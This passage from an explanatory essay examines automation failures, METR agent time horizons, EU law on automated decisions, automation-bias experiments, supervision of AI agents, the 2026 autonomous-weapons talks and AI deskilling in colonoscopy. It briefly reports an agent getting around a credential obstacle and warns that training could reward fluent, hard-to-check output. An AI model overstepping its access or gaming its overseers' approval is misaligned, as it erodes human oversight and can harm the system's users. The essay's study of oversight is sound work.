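as long as *r* is below 1. If *q* is 10%, a system with five links per part has two failures in total, and one with nine links has ten. With ten links or more, the sum has no limit. Slack lowers *q*. In the system with nine links, halving *q* to 5% cuts the expected total from ten failures to fewer than two. The five-second pause in E-mini trading was slack of this kind.

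Safeguards can also interact with the other parts of a system. In the Flash Crash, the market makers' automatic stops removed buyers from a market that was already short of them. The loss of the F/A-18 also fits Perrow's description, because it combined launchers on standby, an automatic mode, a false track and an order to get ready, each fairly harmless alone. But the theory does not explain every disaster in a complicated organisation. Robodebt's averaging, for example, did what the officials who designed it expected.

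In the 1980s researchers including Todd La Porte and Karl Weick began to study organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow because they ran complex, dangerous operations for years with very few serious accidents. These included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear power plants. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations and credited their record to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of treating small errors as warnings.

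The researchers also found that some organisations switch between local improvisation and central control. Perrow had argued that no organisation can do both, even though complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise and tight coupling calls for central control and fixed procedures. An aircraft carrier's crew follows its hierarchy in routine work, but in a busy or dangerous moment whoever knows most about the problem takes charge, whatever their rank.

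Accident records can't easily settle the dispute. Perrow's supporters can say of any safe organisation that its accident has not happened yet. By the rule of three, 30 years without a disaster only rule out rates above one every ten years, so a good record does not refute their claim. But a theory that no record could refute is not much use for predicting accidents. Some of the counterexamples are also less tightly coupled than they look. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart and can tell pilots to circle, which gives them both time to correct a mistake.

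The two accounts agree on more than the debate between them suggests. If high-reliability organisations succeed because people notice small problems and have the authority to act on them, an institution that automates a decision has to keep such people or replace what they did. Colleen Taylor warned about problems with Robodebt, but nobody with authority acted on her warnings. Perrow's advice is safer where a failure would spread faster than anyone could notice it, because better vigilance does little good there. Designers have to add slack or cut links between parts of the system instead.

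### Small errors over long tasks

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task, it has a 36.6% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a task of 100 steps. Its chance is about 50% for 69 steps, about 80% for 22 steps, and 99% for one step.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes data that can be compared with this arithmetic. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

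Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a human expert would take. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found a wider gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In February 2026, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a factor of nearly 14. Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon would have been over four and a half hours.

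These estimates are rough. METR corrected an error in its method in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and nearly all of its tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. The 50% and 80% horizons also come from a single fitted curve, so better performance on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon even if it has become no worse at short ones (METR, 2026).

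Still, the gap suggests that failures are not spread evenly over tasks, and repeated runs confirm this. METR gives each agent six runs at every task. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on each run of every task near its 50% horizon, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of those tasks (2 × 0.5⁶). GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and failed every time on another third.

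An agent can therefore almost always fail at one task even though it is reliable at another of the same length. Suppose that it gets each step right 99.9% of the time on half its tasks and 90% of the time on the other half. It would then complete 67% of 10-step tasks and 45% of 100-step tasks, with nearly all the 100-step successes coming from the half it is good at. If its accuracy per step were the same on every task, completing 67% of 10-step tasks would imply completing only about 2% of 100-step tasks.

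On a graph, this agent seems to become more careful as a task goes on, although its chance of error stays constant throughout any given task. Ord later concluded that agents' risk of failure does decline during a task. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Repeated runs are more informative, and in some of METR's data they suggest that the risk rises during a task. But that conclusion depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as that a task that takes an expert two hours resembles the first two hours of a four-hour task.

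Task length is an imperfect measure of how many steps a task involves. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, but difficulty rises steadily beyond that. So a model that advances from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks has improved much less than one that advances from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

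The kind of work can matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in 35% of those that would take four to eight. If risk depended only on length, doubling the length should have cut 46% to about 21% (0.46²). The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

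Steps and attempts are not always independent, which can lower or raise the risk of failure. The risk falls when agents notice their own errors. An agent that makes an error in 1% of steps but catches nine in ten before they do damage completes 100 steps about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). But repeating a task helps less when failures are correlated. Three independent attempts with a 50% chance each would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time, but if the agent always fails a particular task, more attempts don't help. A second copy of a model is likewise a weak check on the first, because it tends to make the same errors.

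A failed run in METR's tests usually means unfinished or incorrect software. Most such failures harm nobody, so a 50% success rate does not imply a 50% chance of disaster. Longer tasks raise the risk of harm because they give an agent more obstacles to get around, as PocketOS's agent did when it met a credential mismatch. High-stakes work also needs success rates far above 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that an agent succeeds 99% of the time at even one task.

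### When complexity favours the machine

Human specialists face the same complexity, and the comparisons by Grove and colleagues suggest that a formula often handles it better. People lose track when there is too much to watch, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* and the market makers' staff in the Flash Crash did.

Giving a machine more information usually helps as well. In the earlier group of prisoners, of whom 80% reoffend, the best forecast has an average penalty of 0.16. If a new record shows who has a job waiting, and this splits the group into equal halves with reoffending rates of 60% and 100%, the best forecasts have an average penalty of 0.24 in the first half and zero in the second, or 0.12 overall. An extra input can never make the best possible rule worse, since the rule need not use it.

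The risk comes from variables in the world that affect whether a decision is a good one but that the model leaves out. The objection is right about variables in the model, which are the facts the system takes into account. Robodebt, for example, had too few of these because it used a single earnings total in place of fortnightly earnings.

But adding variables to the model also makes the best possible rule harder to find, because the past cases are spread over more combinations. A table with an entry for every combination of Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors would have 2,097,152 entries, and he could have filled only a tiny fraction of them with real prisoners. He added up the factors instead, which requires almost no data but assumes that each factor counts for the same amount whatever the others are. A score like that would subtract a few points for Professor Glotz's broken leg and might still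 predict that he will go to the cinema. More flexible methods can learn that one fact overrides the rest if the data contain enough examples of it.

Inputs can also go missing. If each of 20 inputs is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are available in 82% of cases. With 100 inputs, this falls to 37%. Designers have to decide what the system will do when each one is missing. IFF replies are meant to protect friendly aircraft, but the Patriot computer treated a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, even when a friendly aircraft's equipment had failed.

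Greater complexity gives a machine an advantage over people when records contain the facts that matter, many past cases have known results, and people can find and reverse the machine's mistakes. A bank's fraud filter meets all these conditions. It may weigh hundreds of details of each payment, far more than an analyst could, but it has millions of earlier payments to learn from. Customers soon report the frauds it misses and the payments it wrongly blocks, and the bank can usually correct both kinds of mistake.

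The Patriot missile system faced much less favourable conditions in 2003. Real missiles were rare, the decisive information was often available only outside the battery, and nobody could undo a mistaken hit on an aircraft. A machine may still be the better choice in such conditions if a person would be too slow, but good average performance in other settings is not evidence that it is.

Operators can sometimes simplify a system's environment instead of improving its model. Driverless metro trains have carried passengers for decades on tracks closed to cars and pedestrians, often with doors along the platform edge, so their computers do not need to predict what a cyclist will do. A robotaxi shares its route with other traffic, and a software agent with an access token for a company's whole account may be less restricted than its owner thinks.

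## Whether a human overseer prevents such outcomes

When nobody can test every situation in advance, an obvious safeguard is to have a person check the machine's decisions. European law requires this for many decisions about individuals. The safeguard depends on the person noticing when the machine is wrong, which experiments can test.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. The article is worded as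 a right, but the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the EU's highest court reads it as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because a bank could let a computer refuse loans and have an employee sign the letters. The court considered a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score wanted to know how the scoring worked and to have the data erased. A German court asked whether producing the score was itself an automated decision, even though a separate company used it to refuse the credit.

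The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that an agency that calculates a score automatically is itself making the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when it agrees to, refuses or ends a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the ruling had two grounds. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and people would otherwise lose protection because a bank that buys a score usually cannot explain how the agency calculated it. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* points out that the duty to comply therefore falls on the agency as well as the lender.

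The judgment stops companies from avoiding Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another sign the letter. It doesn't set a percentage of decisions that must match the score to count as "draws strongly", and a percentage might not help. Suppose two banks each refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores. Loan officers at the first bank study an applicant's payslips and reach a view before they see the score, while officers at the second see only the score. Only the second bank's officers depend on the score, even though the refusal rates match. A better test would be to give officers some files with altered scores and count how often their decisions change.

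The EU's AI Act is more specific about what the human must be able to do. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many that score credit, sort job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Their makers must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) criticizes such rules for listing the abilities an overseer needs while barely addressing whether a person can realistically exercise them at each decision.

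### Experiments on automation bias

Knowing that a machine makes mistakes does not reliably protect people from automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some also had a computer aid that announced when something needed attention. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

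In a follow-up experiment, published in 2000 as *Automation Bias and Errors*, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations but did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid gave no warning. Pairs did no better than people working alone. The result for pairs is a reason to doubt the AI Act's general requirement that two people confirm a match from a remote biometric system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. However, the Act requires them to verify the match separately, which may work better than watching the same screen together.

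Specialists show the same bias as students in a simulator, who have little at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The researchers deliberately supplied wrong grades for 12 of the 40 images in the main set. The last column of the table combines the two before it.

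| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right about 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. Only the most experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. These totals do not predict how doctors would perform in a clinic, because no hospital should use a program that is wrong 30% of the time. But the middle columns show that even experts corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions and disagreed with some of the right ones.

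A reviewer can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a human reviewer corrects half of a system's wrong decisions and wrongly overturns 2% of the right ones. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, review lowers the error rate to 4.4%. If the system improves and is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 2.5%. The reviewer may still be worth having if the errors they catch are much more harmful than the ones they introduce.

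*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of the evidence, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by at least 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%.

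The combinations also did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. A welfare agency that gives its caseworkers a good program may therefore make better decisions than before, even though the program would decide better alone. Whether human review improves decisions depends on whether the comparison is with people alone or the program alone. Most of these experiments measured average accuracy on short tasks, so they are weak evidence of whether people catch rare disasters.

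### Supervising AI agents

A radiologist checks one grade at a time, but the supervisor of an AI agent has to follow its plan, the tools it chooses and the results of each step, often faster than anyone can read. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper has no experiment of its own, but it draws on recent studies of people who supervise agents. In one, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced software developers took shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

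Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of its requests for permission. Fatigue could explain this rate, but so could requests that were usually reasonable. Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Neither study shows how many harmful actions the users missed, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that people can supervise its product.

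Poor review could also make the agents worse. Companies train and evaluate models partly on whether users approve of their output. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired people approve whatever sounds fluent, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even harder to check. Training would then reward approval as a proxy for careful approval. Their evidence for this risk is indirect, namely that users tend to prefer models that agree with them.

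One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper responds that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. That difference is real, but Anthropic's experienced users interrupt agents more often, which suggests that people do adapt to some extent.

### How oversight can protect a flawed system

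Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can itself cause harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests people cannot do. The requirement then gives false reassurance, because an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and so adopt a system it could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that official instead of the people who bought or built the system. Robodebt fits part of this account, since the minister responded to public criticism in 2017 by adding a manual step, but the averaging continued.

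Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public could then review this justification and reject it. But evidence about a particular office and program may not exist until someone has tried them together. A small trial, in which the old procedure still settles each case, could provide that evidence without putting many people at risk.

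In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system's reputation and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her description comes close to fitting the officer in the F/A-18 case, who unknowingly approved the missile launch and for whom an Army board recommended a reprimand.

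An overseer who is partly at fault can still be a crumple zone, taking blame that others share. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She neglected her job, but people are known to be bad at monitoring automated systems. Investigators also found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians outside crossings, and that the company did too little to check that its drivers stayed alert. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had earlier decided that there was no basis for charging Uber.

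### When review works

Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that human review can work if overseers have enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, the right intentions and control over their own attention. The child-welfare screeners who resisted wrong risk scores met at least the first two conditions. They could override the score, they could read records, and they had heard the caller's story. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had too little time and outside information to question the computer.

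A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the machine's answer is less likely to copy it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by having people choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an imperfect AI. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask to see it. These obstacles reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people disliked the designs that helped most. A company that judges its software by customer satisfaction may therefore remove the obstacles that make review effective.

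Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view first, take regular breaks, and not review work they would profit from approving. They also suggest planting known errors in the output to see whether the reviewer finds them. If a machine makes one error in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who checks 2,000 decisions will see about two real errors, which is too few to measure how well the reviewer catches them. Fifty planted errors would be enough for a usable estimate. By the rule of three, a reviewer who caught all 50 would probably miss fewer than 6% of similar errors. The reviewer could still miss kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

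Such measures take time, which is not always available. They also cannot guarantee a right answer. A Waymo remote assistant, for example, failed to recognise a school bus's flashing lights. An institution that cannot give reviewers the time and information they need should not count their approval as a safeguard.

### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions that distinguish real human control from a formality. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for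 its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. An automatic brake that stops a train when someone falls on the track could meet both if an engineer understands it and is accountable for it. Cruise's robotaxi failed the first condition even though remote assistants connected to it within seconds. Everyone at Cruise had a reason not to drive a car with a person underneath it, but the car's behaviour did not respond to that reason.

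The account is more useful for explaining what went wrong than for certifying a system in advance. People often have conflicting reasons, such as clearing a lane and checking for injuries, and someone has to decide which the machine should follow. Tracing an outcome to a responsible person also gets harder when hundreds of people each understand only one part of the system. Still, the account's conditions draw attention to design and training, over which the operator usually has no say.

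In *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, Scott Robbins, another philosopher, compares several accounts of the idea and argues that they leave out the prior question of which decisions people should delegate to machines at all. Even if a court built a sentencing program that tracked judges' reasons and had an official responsible for it, Susienka would still object to letting it impose a life sentence. In practice, an agency that begins by asking how to supervise a system has already assumed that it will use one.

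### The autonomous weapons talks of November 2026

Governments faced Robbins's question in Geneva in November 2026, when they discussed whether to ban some autonomous weapons outright. The AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In September, a group of government experts had settled on elements of a possible agreement. The text was "significantly watered down", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), and left open whether the rules would be binding.

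Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted the November conference to order negotiations on a treaty within one year. The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. The Turkish news site Anews reports that the experts will keep developing an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and will recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The states agreed to "elaborate" an agreement instead.

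Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an "instrument", but that figure may overstate support for a treaty because an instrument can also be non-binding.

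The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, as WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported at the start of the talks. Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) adds that India and Turkey supported the American preference for guidelines. Reports conflict on France and Germany. WGCU says both wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, says they preferred a non-binding agreement, as did Britain, Japan and South Korea.

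Supporters of a treaty argue that these weapons cannot comply with existing law. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is wounded or surrendering, and a Red Cross legal adviser told WGCU that machines cannot recognize this as a person can. The Red Cross also worries that the weapons behave unpredictably. Human rights groups add that cheap versions could reach terrorists or repressive police forces, and that no one might be held responsible for unlawful killings.

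The United States bases its case on the existing laws of war. It told an earlier meeting of the experts that these laws provide a "comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons (United States, 2019). In 2026 it proposed five years of work on non-binding rules. According to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site relaying Newsweek, it argued that governments could adopt and update such rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it. The United States also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians.

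That last claim is plausible, as the USS *Vincennes* case suggests. But it supports allowing some autonomous functions, and the Red Cross's proposal would also allow some. The proposal would ban weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The American point about speed is reasonable for technical standards, which can become outdated, but less reasonable for a ban on machines that target people.

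A ban on autonomous weapons attacking certain classes of target would also avoid much of the difficulty with human approval, because it would not depend on anyone's vigilance in the last minute. A treaty that required only an operator's consent to each attack could leave that operator as poorly placed to refuse as the Patriot crews were in 2003. However, inspectors would find it hard to tell from outside what a weapon's software allows.

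States that want binding rules can negotiate them without waiting for consensus. Governments frustrated by slow talks on landmines negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside the UN process. The United States never ratified it, but WGCU notes that the country stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles over time. Stop Killer Robots has named the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, as a possible place to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

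## How reliance on automated systems affects skill and judgement

An overseer with enough time, information and authority can still fail to correct a machine if they have forgotten how to do its job. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how this happens in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the controls and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and the knowledge to find the fault, but an operator who only watches gets little practice in using either. Bainbridge cited evidence that experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones keep overshooting it. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who spends years watching may end up controlling the process like an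 inexperienced one.

The operator also keeps whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest ones. A passage quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) calls these "an arbitrary collection of tasks", to which designers may have given little thought. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling it, which they may not have in an emergency.

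Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task. It can increase errors in rare, difficult cases even while total errors fall. A hypothetical plant has 1,000 incidents a year, ten of them hard. Operators who handle every incident get 1% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones wrong, or about 11 in total. A machine then takes over the easy incidents and gets 0.1% of them wrong, but the operators, now out of practice, get 30% of the hard ones wrong. Total errors fall to about four, while errors in hard incidents rise from one to three. If an error in a hard incident does ten times as much damage as one in an easy incident, total damage rises.

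### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. Some clinics now use AI programs that analyse the video as the doctor works and mark possible growths on the screen.

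Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the clinics used AI on some days and not on others. This let the researchers compare the same doctors' unassisted examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

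Before the program arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 unassisted examinations (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

But a comparison of two periods reflects everything that changed between them. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 of the study's examinations before the software arrived and 1,382 in a period of about the same length afterwards. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Statistical adjustment can only correct for what the clinics recorded. They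 had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and did not know the reason for 37% of the examinations.

A comparison group of similar clinics without AI would have helped show how much of the six-percentage-point drop in the Polish study was due to AI. If the detection rate at those clinics had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same winter, only two of the six points could be attributed to AI.

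The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of them, more than in the unassisted examinations of the same months but less than the 28.4% before the program arrived. If the doctors had become less careful only on days without AI, they should have found adenomas in the assisted examinations at least as often as before. The patients may have changed, or the doctors may also have searched less carefully with AI on, but the drop from 28.4% was not statistically significant and could be chance.

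The fall may also matter less for patients than it seems. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 unassisted examinations, although the study was too small to rule out a modest drop.

### Gains with AI switched on

The evidence that AI helps doctors find adenomas is much stronger than the evidence that it harms their skill. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) pooled 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients and found that the program used in the Polish clinics raised the detection rate by 26% in relative terms. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reports that, across five trials, less experienced doctors had detection rates of 46.2%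 with AI and 38.2% without it.

The benefit to patients is less clear. Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and doctors using AI also remove more growths that would never have become cancer, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

Suppose that AI does lower the unassisted rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, but raises the assisted rate to 35.8%, the 26% gain seen in the trials. A clinic that uses AI in a share *s* of its examinations then finds more adenomas than before if

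*s* × 35.8 + (1 − *s*) × 22.4 > 28.4

or in other words if it uses AI in more than about 45% of them. The loss of skill would be a price worth paying in a clinic that almost always has the program running. But at the 25.3% that the Polish clinics actually recorded with AI, no share would be large enough.

Budzyń and colleagues point out that deskilling could also make the trials misleading. If doctors who use AI on some days become worse on the days without it, a trial that compares the two will exaggerate the benefit of AI. In the Polish study, AI appears to raise the detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3% within the later period, but even the higher rate is below that of the earlier period.

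### Norway and Japan

Two other studies did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not need a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

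| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish and Norwegian percentages measure different things, so only the changes within each row can be compared. Among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, the apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. All seven were also learning throughout the study, which lasted more than two years for some of them, and this learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

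The results for experienced doctors are more informative. Their odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding Polish figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian study is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but is compatible with a smaller one. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

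Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, deskilling might fade once doctors stop using AI. The Japanese results do not fit this explanation easily. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But the study covered only one centre, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that the research team included developers of the system.

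Even if AI did cause the Polish decline, disuse is an unlikely reason. The doctors had worked for an average of 27.6 years and still performed almost half of their examinations without AI, so they could hardly have forgotten how in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when the program was off, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. A lapse of attention would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but regular practice without automation, the obvious remedy for Bainbridge's operators, might not be enough to prevent it.

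In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right. The best test would randomly assign some clinics to introduce AI and others to wait, then compare how well clinicians in each group perform examinations without AI.

### Conversations with an AI assistant

People also delegate personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner or whether a friend has treated them badly. No detection rate exists for these decisions, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked instead for conversations in which an AI assistant might weaken a person's judgement. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values.

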